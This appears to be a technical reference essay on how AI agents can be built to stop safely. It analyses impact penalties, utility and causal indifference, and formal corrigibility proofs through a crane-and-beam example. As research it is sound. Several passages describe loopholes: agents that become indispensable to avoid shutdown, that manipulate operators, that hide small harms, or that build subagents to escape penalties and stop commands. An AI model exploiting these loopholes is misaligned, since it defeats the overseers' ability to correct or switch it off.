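The beam is a problem only because it was already in the air when the request came. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner lists "shutdown-safe" among the properties that an impact measure should have, meaning that it should penalise any plan that would have a large impact if somebody disabled the agent halfway through. He argues that AUP qualifies because it calculates the penalty for each action as if the agent then did nothing for a long time, and an inactive agent affects the outside world in much the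 same way as one that is off. If stopping a plan midway would be disastrous, the agent therefore incurs the penalty when it begins the plan.

This is an advantage over a rule that applies only after the request. With the beam on the ground, doing nothing leaves the site in state G. Lifting the beam and then doing nothing leads to F. The penalty for lifting is therefore 214.8 divided by 306.9, or 0.70. Setting the beam down safely at the end of the job adds another 2.15, for the reason given above. The total penalty for the job is 2.85λ, ignoring discounting. If the reward for the job is 1, the agent takes it only when λ is below about 0.35.

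No value of λ produces a crane operator that both does its job and stops safely. With λ at 0.3, the agent lifts beams but drops the one it is holding when told to stop. It has no beam in the air at 0.67 only because it never lifts one.

Turner tested an AUP agent in a small world where it had to cross a dog's path. The agent waited until near the end of its plan, when it could cross without having to stand still in the dog's way. Turner took this as a sign that AUP agents avoid plans in which a lapse would do harm. One reader pointed out that the agent could have crossed safely on an earlier round of the dog's walk, so it may have had no preference about when to cross.

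Readers' main objection concerned tasks like driving. If doing nothing means a crash, then keeping the car on the road counts as a large impact at every step, and the penalty grows with the severity of the crash avoided. If there are enough people at the roadside, the penalty outweighs the reward for arriving, and the agent stops steering. The same objection applies to the falling beam.

Turner suggested that the agent could build a self-driving car and start it with a single action. The penalty would then apply once, to the whole journey. The objector replied that this brings back the problems of comparing with a fixed starting point, since the car would count people's later reactions as its own impact. The agent might also fail to foresee situations where doing nothing is dangerous. Another reader noted that the car, as a successor to the agent, would be harder to interrupt than the agent.

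A critic complained that AUP preserves errors, because after an accident the agent takes the damaged world as its new baseline and has no reason to repair anything. Turner answered that an agent whose model of the world was bad enough to cause the accident shouldn't be trusted with the repair, and should do nothing while people clean up. The critic agreed for cases where people are already moving to shut the agent down, but said that people may take a while to notice an accident, and that some accidents come from earthquakes or bad luck rather than a faulty model. Turner's answer suits an agent whose mistake led to the stop request, but not the beam example, where nobody made an error. Lifting the beam was part of the job, the agent's model of the crane is accurate, and people have no time to step in.

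Since shutdown counts as a large loss, the penalty also covers actions that change the chance of shutdown. Turner calls the result an "approval incentive", because the agent avoids actions that would make people switch it off. He also acknowledges that the agent would do small bad things only if it were practically sure nobody would find out. A reader added that the penalty may also rule out useful actions if they make people even slightly more likely to switch the agent off.

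### Language-model agents

A language model that plays a game or edits code has no Q-values for random auxiliary goals. The system of Overman and Bayati keeps the shape of the AUP penalty and replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers. They tested it on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each option from 0 to 10, one for harm, one for honesty and the others for autonomy, fairness and trust. The researchers set a target rate of violations, and the system adjusted λ as it went along. These are the averages for one game, over ten runs of 100 steps:

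| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths without reducing reward, and the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. In a separate test on coding tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger agent's rate of bad changes close to the target. Overman and Bayati say the method controls a long-run average and is less suited to very rare catastrophes. A stop request in the middle of a dangerous operation may be such a case.

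The games have no action for doing nothing, so for each situation the researchers used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline and counted only violations that the agent could have avoided. This baseline was safe because they picked it using the same list of violations that the test measured.

Neither test included a request to shut down, but the design would avoid one of AUP's problems, since an overseer's score for "switch off" doesn't fall to zero just because the agent can't act afterwards. However, the penalty can still favor switching off over lowering the beam, because it uses the absolute difference between scores. Suppose the baseline action is to do nothing, and all five overseers give it 1 out of 10 because the beam will fall. They also give 1 to switching off at once and 9 to lowering the beam. The penalty is then 0 for switching off and 5 × 8 = 40 for lowering the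 beam. The penalty for lowering the beam would be smaller if the overseers cared less about the scaffolding. If only falls in the score counted, both penalties would be zero and the agent would again have no reason to prefer lowering the beam.

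## What happens to things the agent set in motion before the stop?

The crane is an easy case, because it does nothing once the agent stops sending commands. Other machines on the site may keep running without the agent. Suppose that shortly before the stop request, the agent started a self-driving excavator and gave it a route. The excavator accepts no further commands and will reach a neighbour's fence in 40 steps. A crew was going to move the fence before then, but the stop request has sent the crew home.

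Twenty fence posts will fall whichever plan the agent now picks for the beam. If changes are measured from the state at the stop request, the posts raise the count for plan H from 11 to 31 and for plan L from 1 to 21. The difference is still 10, and only differences affect the agent's choice. A penalty that begins with the stop request therefore lowers both scores equally and doesn't change which plan the agent picks. At best, the agent could stay on and try to block the excavator with the crane, which would prolong the activity that the operators wanted to end.

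Subagents, which are other AI systems that the agent builds or puts to work, can also keep acting after the agent stops. *Human Control* (2023) notes that switching a system off may be ineffective if it has outsourced its work to other agents. Some effects don't need a machine. If the agent has dug a ditch that will flood a cellar in the next heavy rain, the cellar will flood even if the agent is off by then.

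### The half-painted car

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint cars. If the AI has only a shutdown button, it can respond by saving itself to disk and taking no further action, while the nanomachines keep running. An abort button requires the AI to have built the nanomachines so that a single instruction can stop every copy at any time.

An abortable plan has to pass a test at every step t. Write p_t for the part of the plan that the agent has carried out by then, and a_t for the abort that starts there. The requirement is that

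d(p_t followed by a_t, baseline) is small for every t

The penalty applies to the combined effect of the agent's actions before the stop and the shutdown itself. If the agent has released a swarm of nanomachines, destroying the swarm is a large change, but it nearly cancels the large change of releasing it, so the total is small. Switching off only the AI is a small change, but the total is large because the swarm keeps running.

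The baseline now has to come from before the plan began, which brings back the problem with plan D. In the example, the nanomachines destroy themselves, but nothing removes the pink paint from the car. The equivalent abort on the site would stop the excavator and leave the building standing. A measure of total change doesn't distinguish ongoing effects from finished results, so it would rate the abort higher if it also removed the paint.

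The nanomachines obey the instruction only because the agent designed them to before anyone pressed the shutdown button. Designing them this way takes effort, and the agent has to consider that effort worth making while it is still pursuing U_N.

### Why an indifferent agent doesn't prepare

Soares and colleagues consider almost the same case, an agent that writes the control software for a site's heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but according to their Theorem 6, it won't give up any normal utility to do so.

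The reason lies in the correction term that makes the agent indifferent to the button. After a press the agent gets U_S + f, where f depends on its first action a₁:

f(a₁) = E[U_N if no press; a₁] − E[U_S if press; a₁]

Suppose adding a stop command to the excavator reduces normal utility by 0.01 units, and U_S contains a perfect impact penalty, under which the harm from an unstoppable excavator is 1,000 units.

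| | No stop command | Stop command |
|---|---|---|
| U_N if nobody presses | 100 | 99.99 |
| U_S if somebody presses | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction f | 1,100 | 99.99 |
| Total if somebody presses | 100 | 99.99 |

Without the correction, and with an even chance of a press, the agent would include the stop command, because its expected utility would be about 50 with the command and −450 without it. With the correction, the agent leaves the command out, because it gets 100 without the command and 99.99 with it, whether or not anyone presses the button. The correction f offsets whatever the agent loses under U_S, so the result would be the same if the harm were a million units. A better impact penalty inside U_S makes no difference, since f cancels that too.

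Arbital's *Utility indifference* attributes the failure to the minus sign in front of U_S, and adds that an agent able to rewrite itself would not keep its own shutdown function. Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their conditions. An agent that behaves exactly like a U_N maximiser until the button is pressed can't also make sacrifices to keep its subagents obedient. Requiring obedience "at all costs" causes the opposite problem, because the agent would use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

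The theorem applies only where preparing for a safe stop lowers U_N. If U_N already rewards machines that stop safely, for instance because the contractor's insurer requires them, the agent will build them for that reason. But then the safe stop depends on U_N, which the operators don't fully trust.

### Planning for both worlds

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, is a repair. In the notation used here, the agent picks the policy that maximises

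E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, means that the agent imagines the button being set directly, regardless of anything that would normally influence it. The agent plans for both a world where the button is pressed and one where it isn't, and its actions can't change how much weight each world gets. For the excavator, the total is −900 without a stop command and 99.99 with one, so the agent adds the command. According to *Human Control*, causally indifferent agents do not create subagents that disobey shutdown.

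The change also removes an odd incentive in the older method. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent builds an arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. Under the older method, the agent calculates its expected reward given that nobody presses the button. With the arm in place, no press means the coin landed heads, so the agent expects 10 units instead of 5. Under causal indifference, the arm adds nothing to the expected reward, because in the imagined world without a press the coin still lands tails half the time.

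The post *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* imitates the "do" operator with a hidden die. Very rarely, the die jams the button or presses it automatically, and the agent's utility counts only those cases. Pushing on the button has no effect in them, so the agent has no reason to cause or prevent a press. But the agent also ignores nearly everything that will really happen, and this leads to the two problems of the title:

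- The agent acts as if a press had nothing to do with whether people want to press, and it will accept bets that make sense only on that belief.
- In the world where the button jams, people who wanted the agent off will try something else, such as bombs. The agent therefore has a reason to stop them, perhaps by manipulating them beforehand.

*Human Control* adds a case in which the button isn't jammed but the agent can manipulate the operator. The operator wants the agent off half the time, but may fail to ask if manipulated. Manipulation earns the agent slightly more task reward, and a causally indifferent agent chooses it because its formula leaves out any effect on the request. The agent obeys every request it receives, but the operator's average utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had been off.

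For a wind-down, the weights matter as much as these loopholes. With the figures above, the agent adds the stop command even if U_S has only about a hundred-thousandth of the total weight. But with equal weights, it would give up 99 units of normal utility to save 100 units of shutdown utility, even if a stop request came on only one project in a thousand. Chris Olah and Taylor proposed basing the weights on the true probability of a press, by looking for an action that is best given the probability of a press that the action itself produces. That still doesn't settle the exchange rate between U_N and U_S, which is how much building work a safe stop is worth.

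The agent also prepares only for losses that U_S counts. If U_S compares the site with its state at the time of the request, the 20 fallen posts count as changes, so the agent adds the stop command. If U_S compares the site with how it would be had the agent done nothing from the request onwards, the excavator knocks down the fence in the baseline too. The agent then has no reason to add the command, and using it would count as 20 changes.

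Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, instead proposes a safety layer that he proves meets all five conditions of Soares and colleagues, provided the surroundings aren't hostile. He treats subagents as equipment that the agent operates by remote command. This fits an excavator with a receiver better than one that accepts no orders. In his running example, an agent runs a car factory, and people press a button to end the production of petrol cars. The reward after the press covers only new cars, so petrol cars already on the road don't affect it. Holtman also reports that an agent in one of his later papers meets every condition but is still less correctable than one would like.

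### A penalty from the first day

A designer could instead subtract the impact penalty from the agent's reward all the time, so that the agent is penalised for the excavator when it starts it. Whether this favours excavators with a stop command depends on the measure. The inaction rollouts described earlier simulate an agent that does nothing after its next action. The simulated agent never sends a stop command, so the fence falls in the rollout whether or not the excavator has one. Both excavators get the same penalty, and the agent has no reason to spend anything on a stop command. The measure would favour machines with a stop command only if the simulated agent sent it.

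Attainable utility preservation does better in its one-step form, because it measures what the agent could still achieve. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the fence stands, and γ is 0.99. Starting an excavator that the agent can stop leaves the attainable utility at 100. Starting one that it can't stop lowers it to 33.1, because the fence will stand for only 40 more steps. With λ at 0.67 and no other auxiliary rewards, the penalty is zero for the first excavator and 0.45 for the second.

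A large enough task reward can outweigh an impact penalty. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* prevents this by ranking five objectives in strict order: deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and task reward. No amount of task reward can make up for a loss on the other four. However, the low-impact term extends attainable utility preservation, a measure that has a weakness involving subagents.

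### Moving the impact into a subagent

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong shows the weakness with a small grid world. An agent earns 1 point when any robot first reaches a blue button. Its only auxiliary reward is for any robot reaching a red button, and the penalty depends on how easily the agent could make that happen. Parts for a second robot lie beside the agent.

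With stepwise inaction as the baseline, the agent assembles the robot and programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever the agent wants. While building, the agent could still reach the red button as quickly as before, so the penalty stays at zero. Once the robot is running, the agent does nothing forever and incurs no penalty, while the robot can do anything.

Measuring the penalty against a world where the agent never acted restricts the robot more, but not enough. Suppose the penalty counts only gains in ability. The agent starts 8 moves from the red button and incurs a penalty on any square closer than that, so to avoid the penalty it has to take a winding 28-move corridor to the blue button. A robot can walk straight there in 9 moves. The robot's position doesn't affect the penalty, because the formula measures what the agent could do and the agent can't give the robot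 orders. If building the robot takes fewer than 19 turns, the robot reaches the blue button sooner than the agent could through the corridor.

Whether the robot obeys the agent matters for shutdown. If the agent could send the robot to the red button, the robot's abilities would count as the agent's own. A penalty on gains therefore gives the agent a reason to build machines that ignore it, and a machine that ignores all commands also ignores the command to stop. (A receiver that understood only "stop" might avoid this problem, since it adds little to what the agent can achieve.) A penalty on losses can have the opposite effect. When the agent has to give the robot its own legs, it avoids the penalty only if the robot keeps obeying it. That is closer to what a building site needs, but after a stop the agent can no longer give orders, so the operators would need their own way to command the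 robot.

Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine attainable utility preservation, which tries to limit an agent's power, more than they undermine relative reachability, which tries to keep options open. He also argues more generally that, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, an agent can reduce it by restricting its own abilities. In the extreme case, the agent sits in a box inside a powerful robot that is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never arise.

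To include the subagent's abilities in the penalty, the designer would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong compares a robot with fixed programming to a boulder that the agent has set rolling. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder "decided" to turn south, and it is hard to say why the robot is different. One reader traced the loophole to the comparison with inaction, but noted that without that comparison the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming too good at the auxiliary goal. The same reader expected that a robust measure would have to include details of the particular environment. The reply was that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction. But that evidence concerns ordinary side effects, so it does little to show that simple measures would work on an agent clever enough to build a helper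 to escape the penalty.

Turner's main fix was to drop the auxiliary rewards and penalise the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own task. A helper that limited this ability would also limit the agent's success, so the agent would have little reason to build one. Armstrong replied that the no-op still incurs no penalty, and that the agent could time the construction to keep the penalty at zero. The helper would hold the agent back for one turn before setting to work if the agent finished it on schedule, but would start at once if the agent paused for a turn. Building and pausing would then have the same expected value at every step. Turner largely accepted this, but regarded the problem as a flaw in how the formula measures inaction and expected that a better design could remove it.

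Even an agent whose only task is to shut down can have reasons to set things in motion first. Conitzer points out that under some theories of rational choice, it should first help other AIs in the same position to shut down, because its own helpfulness is evidence that they would help it. He suggests adding "without outside help from other AIs" to the goal, which might be enough to remove this incentive.

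### An off-switch in every plan

In a list of safety principles for a fictional civilisation, dath ilan, Yudkowsky proposes that every design and strategy an AI produces should contain an off-switch. He explains the list's origin in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and a forum user reposted it as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. People should be able to abort the designs and strategies one at a time or all together, and get low impact from then on. In his example, an ordinary off-switch stops an animated broom that has to fill a cauldron, but not the other brooms it has animated in the meantime. Yudkowsky assumes a usable definition of low impact, though he admits that the idea is much easier to name than to put into mathematics.

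The condition "one at a time or all together" is demanding in itself, because ten machines that operators can stop separately have 1,024 combinations of on and off, and some are dangerous. Stopping a pump that keeps a trench dry is harmless if the trench is empty, but not if people are working in it or the neighbours have come to rely on the drainage.

Another principle on the list helps by limiting every task in time and ruling out open-ended loops. The excavator could have permission to dig for ten steps at a time, which the agent would have to renew. After the agent switches off, the permission runs out and the excavator stops well short of the fence, without needing a message. But this suits only machines that are safe when they halt, and the pump isn't one of them.

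The agent can easily keep the beam abortable, since it can always lower it in three steps if it keeps a patch of ground clear. Keeping supplier orders cancellable is harder, because the agent has to pay for the right to cancel late. Concrete is the hard case because nobody can unpour a column that has set. Read strictly, a demand for very low net impact at every step therefore forbids the agent to pour any. On a looser reading, the agent must always be close to a point where it can stop and leave sound work behind. Suppose a column takes 30 steps to pour in one go, and the agent can divide it into sections, with each joint adding 5 steps.

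| Sections | Total steps | Longest wait for a safe stopping point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 10 |
| 6 | 55 | 5 |
| 30 | 175 | 1 |

Three sections make the job a third longer and cut the longest wait by two thirds. A safe stopping point at every step makes the job almost six times as long. Few contractors would accept that, and most would settle for three sections or six. The choice depends on how many more steps of pouring the operators would accept after telling the agent to stop, which depends on why they want it to stop. Ten more steps are acceptable if the agent has merely finished early, but even five may be too many if the operators think it is pouring the column in the wrong place.

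## Do proofs of safe shutdown show that stopping does no harm?

Rather than look for a formula that picks the right last actions, some researchers set conditions for the agent and its supervisors and prove that a stop leaves people no worse off whenever those conditions hold. Such a proof would be very useful on the building site, as long as its conditions don't already assume that stopping is harmless.

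### Obedience, vigilance and caution

In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt model a single stop request. The agent makes a first decision, which stands for everything it does before the request. A person sees some of the results and either asks the agent to shut down or doesn't. The agent then makes a second decision, after which it and any subagents either shut down or stay on.

U is what the whole course of events is worth to the person, with zero as a neutral level. (U_N and U_S, by contrast, are goals that designers write for the agent.) Write U_off for what U would be if the agent shut down. Carey and Everitt call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

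- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. The "do" has the same meaning as in causal indifference, so the agent has to obey even a request that nobody would normally make.
- Vigilance: the person asks for a shutdown whenever E[U | what they can see] is less than E[U_off | what they can see].
- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0.

A vigilant person may ask for more shutdowns than necessary, and someone who always asks counts as vigilant whatever the agent does. The expectations also depend on how the agent actually behaves, so if it tends to hide faults, a vigilant owner has to be suspicious of a clean report.

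The three conditions together guarantee that E[U] is at least zero. The proof goes through every situation that the person might see. In some of them, shutting down is better than going on, so a vigilant person asks for it, an obedient agent complies, and the outcome is U_off. In all the others, the expected outcome is already at least as good as shutting down. So in every situation

E[U | situation] ≥ E[U_off | situation]

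and averaging over the situations gives

E[U] ≥ E[U_off] ≥ 0

The last inequality is the caution condition. Obedience and vigilance establish only that people do at least as well as they would by shutting the agent down, and the proof assumes that shutting it down is good enough. Carey and Everitt also prove a version for agents that judge when to shut down without waiting for a request, and it requires the caution condition too.

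A cautious agent can still do harm by stopping. U covers everything the agent has done, so earlier benefits can make up for a bad ending. Suppose the building work so far is worth 15 units, dropping the beam subtracts 10 and lowering it subtracts nothing. U_off is then 5 if the agent halts and drops the beam, and 15 if it lowers the beam. The agent counts as cautious either way. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their conditions allow a similar trade-off with manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as leaving it on was still worthwhile overall.

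Caution also depends on the average utility of stopping. If stopping is worth 2 when no beam is in the air and −10 when one is, and a beam is in the air a tenth of the time, then E[U_off] is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. The agent counts as cautious, even though one stop request in ten may bring a beam down on the scaffolding.

### The agent nobody can afford to stop

The caution condition closes a loophole. An agent can avoid shutdown without disobeying anyone if it makes itself indispensable.

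Suppose the site-control agent has removed the props under a wall and is holding the wall up with a crane. The agent works slowly and wastes materials, so keeping it on is worth −5 to the owner. If it stops, the wall falls, which is worth −20. A well-informed owner leaves it running. The agent is obedient, because it would shut down if asked, and the owner is vigilant, because −5 is better than −20. But the owner still ends up with −5, and never makes a shutdown request that might reveal the problem.

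| What the agent has done | Continuing | Stopping | Does a vigilant owner ask? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the props | −5 | −20 | No | −5 |
| Removed them, but can put them back for 1 unit before switching off | −5 | −1 | Yes | −1 |
| Left the props in place | −5 | 0 | Yes | 0 |

Only the last agent is cautious. The middle row shows that a wind-down also affects whether people dare to use the off switch. Owners are under much more pressure to leave an agent running if it can only halt than if it can put the props back first.

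Non-obstruction, a test Alexander Turner proposed in 2020, sounds stricter but has the same loophole. An agent passes if people would do at least as well with it as they would by shutting it down, even after changing their minds about what they want. Carey and Everitt prove that non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience and vigilance together, provided that the changes of mind don't make people less vigilant. It doesn't require caution, so the agent holding up the wall passes.

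An agent can also become indispensable just by being useful. Conitzer considers an AI whose main goal is its own shutdown and which works inside a sandbox it can escape only if it is dangerously capable. In one scenario, the AI stays in the sandbox for a long time and helps with many things, and people come to depend on it, perhaps even for their survival. It then works out how to reach the off button.

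This is the opposite of the wall problem, where the owner can't safely ask for a stop. Here the AI stops without being asked, so vigilance offers no protection. Conitzer suggests that people could go back to slightly less capable AIs if the damage wasn't too immediate. But if the AI managed to shut itself down because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older systems might now be able to do so too. He recommends puzzles that an AI solves either straight away or never. That makes a late shutdown less likely, but a power cut would still do the same damage.

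### Conditions that depend on what people want

Carey and Everitt give an algorithm that produces a shutdown-instructable agent whenever one is possible. The algorithm maximises an ordinary reward, considering only policies that meet all three conditions. Carey and Everitt find this solution unsatisfactory because two of the conditions, caution and vigilance, are "value-laden", meaning that their definitions include the person's true utility function. A designer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for instructions. Correctable agents were meant to cope with mistakes in their utility function in the first place.

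They hope that the theorem's conditions can be approximated. To keep people vigilant, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, or designers could train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Indifference methods could remove the agent's incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help to detect lies. For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and the future-task method, which favour small or reversible effects without requiring precise knowledge of the person's values. They expect some existing methods to fall short, since the theorem requires vigilance with probability one, and they leave the question of when an approximation is close enough to future work.

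Attainable utility preservation with long inaction rollouts gives the agent some reason not to become indispensable, because it penalises the agent for taking away the props just as it does for lifting a beam. But dependence can also build up through other people's decisions. If the contractor sells the old manual controls because the agent is so reliable, the stepwise baseline includes that sale from then on, and the agent incurs no further penalty as the crew forgets how to work the crane.

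Carey and Everitt don't count obedience as value-laden, but they note that the agent has to understand what shutdown is. Cutting the power is enough for a simple system but may be dangerous for one that runs an electricity network. Ideally, they write, the agent should "cease its influence on the world, and responsibly return control back to the user". If shutdown includes returning control responsibly, obedience doesn't seem free of values, because someone has to judge what counts as responsible.

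### Five goals in strict order

Nayebi objects that earlier formal work on shutdown assumes access to an explicit measure of human utility, and proposes a small set of separate goals instead. Nayebi describes this framework, first posted in July 2025, as the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game. In the one-round version of that game, an assistant and a person each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act without permission (which disables the switch), switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. The assistant can also send messages. If it waits, the person answers ON or OFF. The task utility is u_act if the action goes ahead and u_off if it doesn't, and both lie between −B and B.

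The assistant maximises α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅, where the weights fall from α₁ to α₅:

1. Deference, U₁: 1 for waiting, −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off.
2. Switch access, U₂: minus any change in the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness, U₃: 1 if every sentence it utters is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, U₄: minus the belief-based penalty below.
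5. Task utility, U₅.

The penalty is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that isn't sure what state the world is in. There are k auxiliary rewards u₁ to u_k, each between 0 and 1. Write b′ for the agent's beliefs about the next state given what it and the person have just done, and b_∅ for its beliefs if it had done nothing at this step. Then

BeliefAUP = (1/k) · Σ over i of |E[u_i(S) under b_∅] − E[u_i(S) under b′]|

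Suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, one of which equals 1 when the scaffolding is sound. The agent can't see whether a pole is cracked. It estimates a 0.95 probability that the scaffolding will be sound if it does nothing, and 0.65 if it swings the hook past. If the other two rewards don't change, the penalty is 0.30 / 3 = 0.1.

The original method compares what the agent could achieve later, whereas this formula compares the auxiliary rewards in the next state. A designer who wants to protect future options has to write those options into the auxiliary rewards. Nayebi suggests one reward for the probability that the environment can switch the agent off within a set number of steps, and another for whether the agent's goals and weights are unchanged.

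The weights have to satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅ and α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

where c is the smallest penalty above zero. With B at 1 and c at 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 will do. The swing past the cracked pole then costs 21 × 0.1 = 2.1, while the largest possible gain in task utility is 2.

Under the single-step theorem, every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps the impact penalty at zero. Within those limits it maximises task utility. Nayebi proves this by comparing an assistant that sometimes acts without permission with the same assistant made to wait. Waiting gains 2α₁ from deference, or 68 with the weights above, and loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, or 67, on everything else. Waiting is therefore always better, and similar comparisons rule out lies and high-impact choices.

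A second theorem covers goals the agent has learned imperfectly. With these weights, the probability of failure is at most about 11 times the total error, measured on the scale of the weighted sum, so an error of 0.01 allows a failure rate of up to 11 per cent. Nearly all of this bound comes from the impact penalty, whose margin over task utility is only 0.1.

### Many rounds

The multi-step extension repeats the game for T rounds and requires every subagent the assistant creates to inherit the same five goals. This requirement can apply to a copy of a program, but not to the excavator on a fixed route, which has no goals to inherit. Nayebi also adds a measure of lost control, L, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. Riskier actions raise L faster, and a correctable assistant must not choose an action that raises it more than doing nothing would.

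The guarantees are much weaker over many rounds. The theorem holds only if each safety margin, such as the difference between 68 and 67 above, exceeds 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with α₅ multiplied by B. No margin can reach twice that sum, so γ has to be below one half, and an outcome three rounds away counts for less than an eighth of its value. In the proof, Nayebi acknowledges this difficulty and suggests capping the rewards when γ is higher. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of rounds. With γ at 0.4, ten rounds multiply it by more than 6,000, even before accounting for the difference in margins.

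The promise that people benefit overall has a similar problem. The bound is useful only if the worst expected task utility in any safe round is at least B. But B is the most a round can be worth, so every safe round has to reach that maximum, and even then the bound allows no error.

### One move to off

In the version published in February 2026, shutdown is a single transition. When either side chooses OFF, the agent moves to a state it can't leave and takes no further actions. In the one-round game, the surroundings can keep changing after that, so the beam can still fall. The many-round game instead has one absorbing shutdown state, which yields utility u_off in every later round. A fall after shutdown counts in that game only if the designer has already included it in u_off.

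In the first version, from July 2025, Nayebi assumed that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is. In the later version, Nayebi assumes that the world carries on without the agent for one step. This change reverses the penalty for the beam over the scaffolding. The figures below are this reference's own calculation, using a single auxiliary reward for sound scaffolding.

| Version | What inaction does | Penalty for halting | Penalty for each lowering step |
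|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Leaves the beam in the air | 1 | 0 |
| February 2026 | Lets the beam fall | 0 | 1 |

The newer assumption is more realistic, since a beam falls when nothing holds it up. It also brings back the usual result of stepwise inaction, which is that halting incurs no penalty while a rescue incurs a large one.

Both versions assume caution. The low-impact goal is labelled "Caution / reversibility impact", but the proof that people benefit doesn't derive caution from it. Nayebi assumes "by design" that the expected value of u_off is at least zero, then applies the theorem from *Human Control*. The assumption covers only the initial states, before the assistant has done anything. That is reasonable in a one-round game, but over many rounds it leaves out every situation the agent has brought about, including the wall without props.

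Nayebi also shows that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial. In one example, going ahead is worth −2 and stopping is worth −1. A careless overseer always answers ON, so a perfectly obedient assistant goes ahead and the overseer gets −2. A vigilant overseer would answer OFF but still get −1, so even ideal supervision can't produce a good outcome when stopping is also harmful.

The impact penalty does not affect how the agent stops, because the agent has no choices left after OFF. In the single-step proof, the assistant is already waiting by the time the penalty matters, and the penalty only helps determine which truthful message the assistant sends.

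The operator could still get plan L by treating it as ordinary work. The agent would propose lowering the beam by one step, the operator would answer ON, and after three such rounds the operator would answer OFF. But the agent scores higher by proposing to do nothing, because with three auxiliary rewards and the weights above, each lowering step incurs 21 × ⅓ = 7 in penalties and gains at most 2 in task utility.

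Nayebi mentions a variant that ignores penalties below some margin. A margin of 0.4 would let the agent lower the beam, but would also let it wreck sound scaffolding, because the formula gives both changes a penalty of ⅓.

### What a wind-down of several steps would need

The framework would first need a stage between on and off. After a stop request, the agent could take a restricted set of actions for at most N steps, and the operators could end this stage at any time. The deference goal would have to reward those actions, which now score −1 unless a person approves each one. The rule about lost control would also have to allow some risk from these actions, because moving a beam is riskier than doing nothing.

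The penalty needs a different baseline for this stage, such as the state at the time of the request or a written procedure. It also has to cover what happens after the agent switches off. An auxiliary reward for whether the scaffolding would still be sound ten steps after a halt could do this, and it would help before the request too. At present, the agent incurs no penalty for the risk to the scaffolding when it lifts a beam, because the scaffolding is just as sound in the next state. With the new reward, the agent would incur a penalty as soon as it lifted a beam that a halt would drop.

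Strict priorities make it hard to weigh delay against damage. An agent that ranks early shutdown above low impact drops the beam to save three steps, while one that ranks low impact higher may keep working forever on tiny improvements. Nayebi includes an optional penalty for late shutdown, which multiplies u_off by 1 − L. This works when u_off is positive. But if u_off is −10 and L has reached 0.5, the result is −5, so the formula treats losing control as an improvement.

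A fixed limit avoids the ranking problem. The agent reduces its impact as far as it can within N steps and then switches off, whatever state the site is in. A limit also makes checking easier. Nayebi proves that it is feasible to check whether an agent that may have been tampered with breaks the rules within a limited number of steps, but that no program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever break them. However, N is hard to choose. Three steps are enough for the beam but not for a 30-step concrete pour, and 200 steps would give the agent time to take down the building.

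The caution condition would then have to hold in every state in which someone might ask the agent to stop, with U_off measured at the end of the wind-down. To check this, the designer has to decide how good or bad it would be for people to be left with the beam on the ground, the beam on the scaffolding or half a column of concrete.

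## How is a safe stop defined for machines and software in use today?

Engineers who build factory presses, driverless cars or programs that edit company records already have to decide what the system will do when somebody stops it. Their practice is evidence of how much a designer has to know about a system, and about the people around it, to define a safe stop.

### Three ways to stop a machine

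IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power.

| Category | How the machine stops | When the power goes off | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled | At once | Yes |
| 1 | Controlled, under power | When the machine has stopped | Yes |
| 2 | Controlled, under power | It stays on | No |

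The standard doesn't rank the three stop categories. According to a summary by Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, each machine must have the stops that its risk assessment (a study of how it could hurt people or do damage) and its functional requirements call for. The rules for emergency stops are stricter. According to JVL's motor manual *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, which reproduces them, the designer must use category 0 or 1, depending on the risk assessment, and the emergency stop overrides every other function in every mode. Under category 2, the motor keeps controlling its speed or position even at a standstill, and Eaton, another manufacturer, warns against using it to switch off in dangerous situations.

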